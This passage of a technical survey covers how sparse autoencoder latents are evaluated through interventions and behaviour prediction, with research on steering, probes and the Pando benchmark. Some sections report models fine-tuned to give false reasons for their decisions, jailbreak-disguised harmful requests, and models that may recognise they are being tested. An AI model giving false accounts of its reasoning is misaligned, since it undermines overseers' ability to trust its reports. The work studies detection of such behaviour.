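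Smith and colleagues, for example, were training classifiers to recognise harmful requests from a language model's activations, and used SAE latents to look for flaws in their data. They found that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A classifier could have used that difference to make accurate predictions on held-out examples from the same datasets, so its accuracy would not have revealed the flaw. They noticed it because they could tell what the latents responded to, although they think they could probably have found it without an SAE, given more time.

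It is also easier to fix some of the weaknesses of interpretability scores than to replace the standard itself. Researchers can include harder inactive passages, measure sensitivity, weight latents by frequency and check a sample of the automated scores against human judgement. Paulo and Belrose regard human evaluation as the gold standard and accept language models' scores only to the extent that those scores agree with it.

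The standard favours concepts that people already have. OpenAI warned in 2023 that a network might represent concepts that humans don't understand or have no words for. A researcher who kept only the latents with good descriptions would discard those concepts and raise the interpretability score. Measuring how much worse the remaining latents reconstruct the activations or predict held-out units would show how much had been lost.

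## Causal intervention as a standard

If a latent represents the continent a city is in, changing it should change a language model's answer to a question about the city's continent. Researchers can test this by editing the latent while the model runs. Neither held-out prediction nor a good description provides this evidence, because both rely only on activity the model produces without intervention.

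### Ablation, steering and patching

The three common interventions on a sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent follow the same steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt up to the layer that the SAE reads.
2. Encode the activation vector into latents and choose a new value for one of them.
3. Change the activation vector to match, and let the later layers finish the calculation.
4. Compare the output with the output of an unedited run.

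Because an SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, researchers usually add the reconstruction error back after the edit. Otherwise that error could change the output too. The edit then moves the vector only along the latent's dictionary direction $\mathbf{d}_j$:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (c - z_j)\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

Here $z_j$ is the latent's current value and $c$ is the new one. Ablation sets $c$ to zero or to the latent's average value. Steering sets $c$ to a high value or to $z_j$ plus a fixed amount. Activation patching copies $c$ from a run on a different prompt.

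Suppose the activation vector is (5, 2), the latent's value is 3 and its direction is (0.6, 0.8). Ablation gives (3.2, −0.4). Patching in a value of 1 gives (3.8, 0.4). Steering by adding 10 gives (11, 10), which is much further from the original.

Measuring each effect exactly takes a separate run for every latent. A cheaper estimate multiplies the edit by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each unit changes. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, call the average of this estimate the intervention's attribution:

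$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(\mathbf{x})^{\top}\,\nabla F(\mathbf{x})\right]$$

where $\Delta(\mathbf{x})$ is the edit and $F$ is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the right answer. One backward pass through the model per prompt gives the gradient for every latent at once, but the estimate is reliable only for small edits.

### Changing one attribute at a time

An intervention that changes the intended answer may also change many others. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests whether intervening on an entity's latents can change one of its attributes without changing the others. The dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with four to six attributes for each type.

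To test the latents for a city's continent, researchers run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the latents' values at the last token of the city's name. They then run the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and replace the same latents' values with those from Tokyo. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". If they make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", the answer should still be "French".

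Let $A$ be the target attribute, $E$ the entity in the prompt and $E'$ the entity that supplies the new values. The two scores are

$$\text{Cause}(A) = \Pr\left[\text{answer about } A \text{ is } A_{E'}\right]$$

$$\text{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}\sum_{A^{*}\neq A}\Pr\left[\text{answer about } A^{*} \text{ is } A^{*}_{E}\right]$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attributes and $A_E$ is the value of attribute $A$ for entity $E$. The overall score is the average of Cause and Iso.

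For Llama-2-7B, an SAE with 16,384 latents scored 48.6 per cent on new entities. Principal component analysis scored 39.5, and replacing the whole activation vector scored 40.5. The best method, which learns directions by training on both goals, scored 60.1. These averages can mislead, because on prompts the model answers correctly, an edit that did nothing would get 0 for Cause and 100 for Iso, and its average of 50 would beat the SAE. Huang and colleagues also passed the edited latents through the SAE's decoder without adding back the reconstruction error, which may have lowered the SAE's score.

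A low score doesn't always mean the latents are bad. None of the methods that learned from labelled examples could fully separate a city's country from its language, so the model itself may not represent them separately. High scores also need checking, because Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random dictionaries can match trained ones on RAVEL. SCR and TPP, two ablation scores in SAEBench, also have flaws.

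### Prediction without causation

A latent can predict a unit perfectly and still have no effect on what the network does. Consider a network in which one cause, $c$, drives two units, and only the first affects the output:

$$A = c, \qquad B = c, \qquad y = 3A$$

Suppose a latent reads its value from $B$, and its dictionary direction also lies along $B$. If we withheld $A$ and fitted a decoder to predict it from the latent, the latent would get a perfect score. On an input with $c = 2$, both units equal 2 and the output is 6. Ablating the latent sets $B$ to zero but leaves $A$ at 2 and the output at 6.

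If the SAE had read both units, it would probably have learned a single latent whose direction has components along both, since this reconstructs them with fewer active latents. Ablating that latent would reduce the output to zero but would not show which of the two units the output depends on.

The three networks below give identical outputs on every natural input, so more observations of the same kind would not distinguish them. Their outputs differ only when someone changes $B$ separately from $A$.

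| Network | Output when $A = B = 2$ | Output after setting $B$ to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| $y = 3A$ | 6 | 6 |
| $y = 3B$ | 6 | 0 |
| $y = 1.5A + 1.5B$ | 6 | 3 |

Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the activations in a dataset never vary in some direction, an edit in that direction could have any effect, positive or negative, and still be consistent with the observations. The proof covers correlations, differences between averages and the coefficients of linear classifiers. In their own evaluation, each group had at most eleven prompts, so almost all of a typical steering edit lay in directions in which the activations did not vary. A larger and more varied set of prompts would make the result matter less in practice, because it would leave less room for disagreement between the observations and the effects of edits.

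The experiments covered four pairs of language models and SAEs and eleven tasks. When ablating a latent changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 per cent of cases. A linear regression from the latent's activity to the output did so in 17 to 35 per cent. The regression used activity at the last token alone, so it predicted no change for latents that were active only earlier, which may account for some of its errors.

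Ranking latents by their association with a task can be misleading. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent most strongly associated with this task barely changed the probability, while ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the edit was only a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues selected this example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

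Neuroscientists have the same difficulty. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which an object's category could be decoded from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorised the object.

### Effects that never occur naturally

Interventions can mislead in the opposite direction, by creating a state that the network never reaches. Suppose we add a term to the first network:

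$$y = 3A + 10\max(0,\; B - A - 1)$$

On natural inputs $A$ and $B$ are equal, so the new term is zero and $B$ has no influence on the output. If we steer $B$ from 2 to 5 and leave $A$ at 2, the output rises from 6 to 26. A researcher could conclude that $B$ controls the output, although it never does so on a natural input.

Huang and colleagues prefer patching because most possible interventions would set activations to values that no input produces. Patching uses a value that some input does produce, but it may still create a combination of values that no input produces. For example, copying $B = 5$ from another input gives the same misleading output of 26, because $B = 5$ never occurs together with $A = 2$.

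Language models can also repeat a single word when researchers amplify a latent too much. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) amplified a Gemma latent that responds to the word "primary". A moderate increase had no useful effect, and a large one made the model repeat "school" over and over. Amplifying another latent made the model write fluent sentences about hair at a suitable strength, but only the word "hair" at a higher one.

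An intervention may have a real effect that has little to do with the task under study. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) identified the attention heads and MLP blocks that mattered most for each of six tasks in five models. Removing a task's own components lowered accuracy more than removing another task's components, but only by 0.7 percentage points with one method of estimating importance and 5.4 points with a second. Different tasks shared many of the same important MLP blocks, so removing either set of components did general damage. Individual neurons were more specific to each task, but the important ones varied greatly from one example to the next. RAVEL's isolation score addresses this problem by measuring whether other answers stay the same.

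The rest of a network may also react to an intervention. Suddenly silencing a song region in a zebra finch's brain impairs the bird's singing at once, but its singing recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing disrupts downstream circuits, so its effect is larger than the region's own contribution. In language models, later components can partly compensate for a missing attention head, and the effect of ablation is then smaller than the head's normal contribution.

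### Whether interventions make prediction unnecessary

Neuroscientists rely on held-out prediction partly because they can seldom intervene, whereas interpretability researchers can edit any latent and compute gradients that answer questions observation leaves open. Using co-smoothing on language models could therefore mean copying a workaround for a problem that these models do not have. This objection is convincing for claims about what a model uses. In the small network above, a latent with no effect gets a perfect score on held-out prediction, and a single ablation is enough to show that it has no effect.

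One reply is that most interventions test latents one at a time. If two latents can do the same job, ablating either one alone may change nothing, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that neither matters. Hu and colleagues report a similar arrangement in mice preparing to move. After one side of a frontal motor area was briefly silenced, its activity quickly recovered with help from the other side, but when both sides were silenced, it did not recover before the movement was due. Testing all pairs in a dictionary of 73,728 latents would take about 2.7 billion interventions, and gradients don't help much because they estimate the effects of small, separate edits. Held-out prediction uses all the latents together, but it can't show which of them are redundant in the model's calculation.

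A second reply is that the result depends on the strength of the intervention. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *AxBench* that stronger steering always made responses follow instructions less well. In earlier layers, as the strength increased, the target concept appeared more often at first and then less often. A latent can therefore look useful or useless depending on the strength chosen. Held-out prediction doesn't involve an intervention strength, but researchers still have to choose which units to withhold and how much data to give the decoder.

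The reply about coverage is stronger. Researchers add the reconstruction error back, so anything the dictionary fails to represent stays in the activation vector and still affects the output. A dictionary with one perfect latent for a city's country and nothing else useful could pass every causal test of that latent. Held-out prediction would show that the dictionary had missed most of the shared activity, but so would reconstruction loss. The need for coverage is therefore a reason to combine interventions with another test, but that test need not be co-smoothing.

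### Predicting unseen interventions

Researchers can also hold out the results of interventions. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) ask whether the effects of individual latents predict the effect of changing several together. For each prompt, they take the 16 most active latents and remove different combinations of them, leaving the rest of the activation vector unchanged. Of the 65,536 possible combinations, they measure the model's response to 384, fit a simple formula to 256 of these, and use it to predict the other 128.

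The simplest formula adds up a separate effect for each latent. The share of the variation that it leaves unexplained is the first-order SAE additivity residual:

$$\text{SAR}_1 = \frac{\text{variance left by the best additive formula}}{\text{total variance across combinations}}$$

Suppose there are only two latents. The response is 0 with neither present, 2 with either one alone, and 8 with both. Adding the separate effects would give 4 for the pair, so the latents reinforce each other. The variance over the four combinations is 9, and the best additive formula leaves 1 of it unexplained, so the residual is 1/9, or about 11 per cent.

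Ma and colleagues tested six behaviours, including subject–verb agreement and factual recall, in three language models. The additive formula worked well in most cases, but adding a term for each pair of latents improved the ranking of held-out combinations in all 18 cases, raising the average rank correlation between predicted and measured responses from 0.978 to 0.996.

They also replaced each set of latents with random rotations of it, which span the same space and have the same sum. The original latents had a lower residual in all 18 cases. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the typical residual was 0.022 for the latents and 0.120 for the rotations. Predicting held-out interventions can therefore distinguish between bases, whereas predicting held-out units with a free linear decoder cannot.

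The comparison may favour the original latents, however. Removing a latent sets it to zero, while removing a rotated component can make some of the original latents negative or stronger than they were. The rotations could therefore have larger residuals partly because they push the model into less natural states. The test also covers only new combinations of latents whose effects the researchers have already measured on the same prompt, so it doesn't show whether they can predict the effect of a latent they have never changed.

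Predictions were less accurate for steering. With 16 published steering directions in Llama-3.1-8B, the additive formula's rank correlation with the overall response on a set of difficult exam questions was only 0.587. Including pairs of directions raised it to 0.779, but 39 per cent of the variation remained unexplained. Reconstruction loss would have been a poor substitute for this test. Across six SAEs for a smaller Gemma model, a higher additivity residual went with more mistakes about whether a combination would raise or lower the response, while reconstruction error had almost no relation to the number of mistakes.

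### AxBench and its revisions

Wu and colleagues compared SAEs with simpler ways of detecting and controlling concepts in two Gemma-2 models. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers from automated descriptions of SAE latents. A language model scored each steered response from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. Wang and colleagues used the same criteria. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a response that scores zero on any of them scores zero overall.

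For detection, they report the probability that a method ranks a passage with the concept above one without it. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (training small additions to the model's weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both detection and steering) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
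| SAE latent with a matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent that best detects the concept in labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear classifier's direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The gap between detection and steering is direct evidence that good prediction doesn't guarantee causal control in real models. Choosing SAE latents by how well they detect a concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. The linear classifier was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. The weak link that Wang and colleagues found between interpretability and steering also supports this conclusion.

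Part of the SAEs' poor result came from the choice of latents. Arad and colleagues distinguished latents that respond to a concept in the input from latents that make the model write about it, and found that few do both. They amplified each latent once on a neutral prompt and kept it only if the words associated with its direction became much more likely. With this filter, the steering scores in the two layers of Gemma-2-9B were 0.546 and 0.470, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in the original study. The filter explains only part of the difference, since their unfiltered scores were already 0.293 and 0.387. The filtered averages also leave out concepts whose latents failed the test, so they aren't fully comparable with the other methods' scores. Prompting scored about 1.07 in both layers.

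Better labels may matter as much as a causal filter. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched latents with the tags that people had given to posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. Steering with the best-matched latents, each at its own best strength, came close to AxBench's LoRA score but fell short of prompting. Leaving out the causal filter made only a modest difference. Latents that predict a concept can therefore steer well in some conditions, perhaps when the labels are accurate and the concepts are common. However, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that picking the latents with the highest correlation scores does not give the best steering.

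Later results comparing steering with prompting are mixed. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) combines up to 100 latents and reports higher scores than prompting in five of seven modes on Gemma-2-9B. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests steering on more realistic tasks, including software agents that use tools over several turns. In all three models, prompting beat every reported steering method at following instructions and at completing follow-up steps. On one model, a method based on principal components made slightly better first decisions than prompting (42.0 against 40.5 per cent) but succeeded less often at the follow-up (16.3 against 24.5 per cent).

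Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting is hard to beat as a baseline because developers train these models to follow instructions. A latent could correctly identify something the model uses and still control the model less effectively than a prompt. Steering scores are therefore more informative for comparing latents with one another than for comparing them with prompts.

### Causal evidence and generalisation

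Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers need causal evidence to know when a finding will hold beyond the data they tested. They use Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question. Questions at the lowest level are about which things occur together, those at the second are about the average effect of an intervention, and those at the highest are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at a higher one. Held-out prediction, however accurate, provides evidence only at the lowest level, while ablation and steering provide it at the second.

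A classifier may accurately detect from a model's activations that the model is about to refuse a request. This shows that the activations contain information about refusal, but an earlier layer could be causing both the refusal and the activity that the classifier reads. If changing that activity changes how often the model refuses, then the intervention works on the tested prompts, though it might still fail against a new way of tricking the model into answering.

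Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the evidence supported, often because of words such as "encodes". The figure depends on how readers interpret such words, so it is better evidence of ambiguous language than of false findings.

An intervention also does not establish what a latent does. Joshi and colleagues accept that successful steering gives researchers a way to control a behaviour, but not that it shows the model uses the same direction without steering. Hu and colleagues recommend stating in advance what operation a component performs, then predicting where and when an intervention will have effects and what should stay the same. For an SAE latent, researchers could write down these predictions using one set of prompts and test them on prompts of a different kind.

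## Predicting held-out behaviour

Researchers often study latents because they want to know what a model will do on inputs that nobody has tried. A behavioural version of the held-out standard tests this directly. An observer receives information about a model's internals on some inputs and predicts the model's outputs on others. The observer can be a person, a statistical classifier or another language model. Neuroscientists do something similar when they decode an animal's movements from latents, but an observer of a language model can often guess its next answer from its previous ones. The relevant score is therefore a difference:

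$$\text{gain} = \text{Acc}(D, W) - \text{Acc}(D)$$

$D$ is a set of example inputs with the model's outputs, and $W$ is an interpretability tool's description of the model's activity on those examples. Acc is the share of new outputs that the observer predicts correctly. $W$ must not include the model's full activations on the new input, because the observer could then calculate the output by running the remaining layers.

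### Three prediction tasks

Researchers have used the word "prediction" for three different tests.

| Task | What the observer predicts | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Concept classification | Whether a text has some property, such as being in French | Labels, usually from people |
| Decision prediction | What the model will answer, or whether it will be right | The model's output on the new input |
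| Counterfactual prediction | Whether a change to the prompt would change the answer | The model's outputs before and after the change |

Concept classification doesn't involve the model's behaviour. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn that a useful predictor isn't necessarily a variable the model uses.

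The other two tasks come from an older idea called simulatability. In 2017 Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed testing an explanation by whether it helps people predict a model's output. In 2023 Yanda Chen and colleagues used the term counterfactual simulatability for a version in which the observer predicts the model's behaviour on related, altered inputs.

Altered inputs can separate explanations that fit the original data equally well. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a neuron that makes a translation model choose masculine Spanish words. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron might respond to doctors or to men. The two explanations differ only in what they predict for other sentences, such as one about a female doctor. Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to make such predictions,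 and rate sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as "maybe" able to do so.

### Sparse probes against ordinary probes

A probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept from a model's activations. A sparse probe uses a few SAE latents as inputs instead. If the SAE has one latent for the concept, the probe should need few examples to find that latent and should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

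In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They took Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each text and encoded them with published SAEs. For each task, they kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between positive and negative training examples, and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with five kinds of classifier that used the original activations.

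With so many SAEs and classifiers, some SAE probe would beat the others on a given test set by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used validation data to choose a method for each task, then tested that method on new data. They measured whether including SAE probes among the options improved the test results. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

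SAE probes also failed to help under harder conditions:

- With between 2 and 1,024 training examples, adding them to the quiver brought no meaningful average gain.
- The same was true when positive examples made up anything from 5 to 95 per cent of the data.
- When Kantamneni and colleagues gave up to half the training examples the wrong label, SAE probes did no better on average than logistic regression on the activations.
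- On eight datasets with altered test texts, such as translations, SAE probes often generalised worse.

The result for small training sets bears directly on few-shot co-smoothing, which likewise depends on how much a decoder can learn from few examples.

A probe can fail on altered texts. For example, one latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, where AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On French translations the AUC fell to 0.64, because the latent did not respond to the French phrase. A researcher given a description such as "mentions of living rooms" would have expected it to respond in both languages.

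The choice of baseline changed the results. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2 per cent of datasets. When Kantamneni and colleagues used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, the figure rose to 19.6 per cent, but the baseline probes still had access to only one token. Adding a baseline probe that learns which tokens to attend to reduced the figure to 8.7 per cent.

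Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels first published more favourable results in a blog post, and later added a note that their findings had become "substantially more negative". They had also been impressed that SAE latents exposed errors in datasets. One latent seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences that a standard grammar dataset had labelled as correct, but ordinary logistic regression also found such errors.

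### Harmful requests and later results

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a more demanding test of generalisation. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, some disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The final test used other datasets and two jailbreaks that were not in the training data. A linear probe on the original activations had an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and above 0.999 on the final test.

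Probes with a single SAE latent could not fit even the training data well. Probes with about 20 latents did well on new examples of the same kind but distinctly worse on the final test. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. The comparison may have understated the SAEs' usefulness, because Smith and colleagues had used SAE latents to find formatting flaws, and correcting those flaws helped the linear probe too. After these results and similar ones from other groups, they gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority but still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour.

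Later work hasn't reversed the conclusion. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces SAEs that beat older ones at sparse probing in SAEBench, but only marginally on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. The interpretability company Goodfire argues that recent evaluations may underestimate SAEs because they mostly used clean labels and test data similar to the training data. That objection has limited force against these two studies. Kantamneni and colleagues deliberately corrupted labels, and both groups used test data that differed from the training data, although Kantamneni and colleagues did so for only eight datasets.

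Some researchers have reported that SAE classifiers beat ordinary ones. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that one such study compared SAE classifiers with baselines that used only the last token. They caution that this may not fully explain the disagreement, because the studies also differed in their models, data and ways of choosing latents.

### Pando

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested whether interpretability tools help an observer predict a model's decisions. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, each to follow a different hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car, watch a film or flag a policy violation. Every input listed ten fields, such as a car's colour, price and horsepower, and each rule was a decision tree that used one to four of them. A two-field rule might recommend new cars below $40,000 and used cars below $15,000.

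They also controlled what the models said about themselves. A third of the models learned to give their decision and the true reason for it. Another third learned to give a false reason, taken from a rule about entirely different fields. The rest learned only to answer yes or no.

For each model, Zhong and colleagues collected decisions on 100 inputs and chose ten at random as examples. GPT-5.1 received the ten examples and the output of at most one tool, and proposed a rule to explain the model's decisions. GPT-4.1 then used that rule to predict the model's decisions on the other 90 inputs. The table gives the percentage of these predictions that were correct.

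| Information besides the ten examples | Models trained to give no reason | True reason | False reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE latents with descriptions | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing with transcoders | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |

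Gradients measure how strongly each part of the input affects the model's preference for "yes" over "no". Relevance patching modifies this calculation. The logit lens converts activity in the middle layers directly into next-token predictions. Only relevance patching and gradients helped consistently. With SAE latents, accuracy was about the same as with the examples alone.

When models gave true reasons, asking for those reasons worked better than any internal tool. In these cases, relevance patching's gain of 6.4 points over the examples alone would look impressive, but a researcher could have learned more by asking the model to complete "yes, because". Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder.

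The tools' advantage was larger when the observer had less information. With three examples instead of ten, relevance patching added about 10 points for models that gave no reason or a false one. The advantage was 6.5 points for two-field rules but only 3.6 for four-field rules, even though relevance patching was still much better than the examples alone at identifying the right fields. A four-field tree has 15 branching points, and ten examples give little information about where each point divides the inputs.

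### How much internal access can add

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any internal tool can help. Let $Y$ be the model's decision on a new input $X$, and let $V$ be the reason that the model gives for its decisions. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible observer, then

$$0 \le \text{Acc}^*(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^*(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

The mutual information $I$ measures only what the tool's output adds beyond the examples, the stated reason and the new input. This gain cannot be negative, because an ideal observer can ignore the tool.

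The best observer estimates the probability $\eta$ of a "yes" and chooses the likelier answer, so its expected accuracy is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \mathbb{E}\,|\eta - \tfrac{1}{2}|$. The tool can raise this accuracy by at most the average amount it changes $\eta$. Pinsker's inequality bounds that change in terms of the information gained, which gives the upper limit.

Suppose an observer gives "yes" a probability of 0.6. A tool's output then changes this to 0.9 half the time and to 0.3 the other half. Accuracy rises from 60 to 80 per cent. The mutual information is about 0.205 in natural units, so the limit allows a gain of up to 32 points. If the tool had changed the probability only to 0.7 or 0.5, it would have provided some information but no gain in accuracy, because "yes" would never have become the worse guess. A tool that doesn't improve accuracy may still provide information about the decision.

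The theorem applies to ideal observers, and GPT-5.1 is not one. Zhong and colleagues also tried a program that samples possible decision trees, keeps those consistent with the examples and takes a majority vote. Without access to the model's internals, it scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 per cent in the table's three columns. Relevance patching beat it by only 2.6, 3.1 and 0.2 points. The program has an unfair advantage because it considers only decision trees, and the rule is one. Still, its results show that part of a tool's apparent gain can come from helping a reader who makes poor use of the examples.

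### Which fields the tools respond to

To find out why most tools failed, Zhong and colleagues removed the language-model reader and examined the tools' numbers. For 80 of the car models, they calculated the importance each tool assigned to each of five fields. They then asked how much of the variation in these scores depended on which field was scored, on its value, and on whether the hidden rule used it.

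| Tool | Which field it is | Added by its value | Added by whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE latents, by activity | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| SAE latents, weighted by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The logit lens mostly indicated that the input mentioned a field such as the car's colour, whether or not that field affected the decision. Relevance patching mainly distinguished the fields the rule used from those it didn't. This agrees with the causal experiments in which gradients predicted the effects of ablation much better than correlations did.

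The SAE scores may understate what the latents contain. Zhong and colleagues added up the activity of latents whose automated descriptions mentioned a field, so they would have missed a relevant latent with a poor description. The SAEs also came from Gemma Scope, a collection Google DeepMind released before these models existed, so none of the latents had been trained on the new rules.

Pando has other limits. The models are small, the rules are artificial, and every relevant field appears explicitly in the input. Unlike a real investigator, the observer cannot choose which examples to request. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that fail in this simple setting are unlikely to succeed in a harder one. That is plausible for methods that work the same way on any model, but less certain for SAEs, which might do better on behaviour the model had already learned when the SAEs were trained.

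### Predicting when a model will be right

Other researchers try to predict a model's mistakes. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) used tasks for which researchers had already identified some of the model's internal steps. In one task, the model decides whether an item's price lies between two limits. The test inputs included irrelevant changes that made the model less accurate, such as a lira sign in place of a dollar sign.

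The study's best method takes the part of the activation vector that represents an important intermediate result in a new prompt and copies it into prompts the model has already answered correctly. If the model then tends to give the answer it gave to the new prompt, the method predicts that this answer is right. On altered inputs, it raised the average AUC by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods, which used the model's confidence or ordinary probes. The result supports using causal variables for prediction, but the researchers found those variables with a supervised search, not an SAE.

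A variable can also predict behaviour without causing it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) compares many models trained on the same tasks. Certain attention patterns predicted which models would apply a hierarchical rule to unfamiliar inputs, even where causal tests suggested that the patterns suppressed that behaviour. A researcher could still use such a pattern to forecast behaviour, but changing it might have the opposite effect from the one the correlation suggests.

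In larger models, the results so far favour simple methods. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) predicts when GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B will use a tool. Probes on the original activations beat probes on SAE latents on every reported measure. The researchers kept the SAE version because people can inspect which latents led to a warning.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of whether a model that solves an olympiad mathematics problem can also solve altered versions of it. In pilot tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe reached 58 per cent accuracy and signals of the model's confidence as it reasoned reached 69 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

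### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

The hidden rules in Pando were artificial, but language models also do unexpected things in ordinary conversations. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) describes a system that finds and investigates such behaviour. In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script with a function for generating random numbers, and Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's parameters had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the system renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts.

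The system samples 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour, proposes causes and tests them by editing the prompts. Each experiment provides a claim for an observer to judge, such as "renaming the parameters would change how often this mistake occurs by at least 30 percentage points". To avoid borderline cases, Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true only if the measured change was at least 50 points, and as false only if it was at most 15.

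The observer, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It could also use one of three tools up to five times. The first, the SAE tool, listed the 15 most active latents and their descriptions at up to 32 tokens per use. The second was a natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation vector in words. The third was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

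None of the tools improved on reading the conversation alone. For 1,294 claims about Gemma, the change in AUC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004 across all settings tested, and every confidence interval included zero. The result was similar for a second target model and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro acted as the observer.

The tools often identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. For claims about edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output included an explicit causal link only 0.6 per cent of the time. Pando's results are a reason to try gradients, which estimate influence instead of listing what is active, but Karvonen and colleagues didn't test them. They excluded steering and patching because changing the model's activity would come close to running the experiment whose result the observer had to predict.

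Doing well on this test has no direct use, because anyone who can run the model can edit the prompt and see what happens. Karvonen and colleagues defend the test as a proxy for questions that editing the prompt can't settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it privately recognised that it was being tested. Researchers need a proxy because they can check a tool's accuracy only on questions with known answers, and these tools are most valuable on questions without them. The proxy is informative only if the two kinds of question depend on similar internal processes. The best achievable score is also unknown, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the model.

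### A matched outside observer

In these studies, how useful latents appear depends heavily on what they are compared with. A fair comparison gives an outside observer the same examples, the same opportunity to question the model and a comparably good method for using both. For classification tasks, a fair comparison uses a well-designed probe with the same labels and access to the same tokens.

Even a model's own access to its internal state may add little when predicting its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how prompt edits would affect their own behaviour. They also trained each model on the same kind of data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The trained models had apparently learned general facts about the target model's behaviour, which a different model could learn equally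 well.

One reply is that interpretability tools are better at suggesting hypotheses than at testing them. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had helped explain a model's behaviour. They described each behaviour to older Claude models without giving the cause. In at least 6 of 10 attempts, the reported cause was among the model's first three guesses. However, the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions and may have unintentionally included helpful details.

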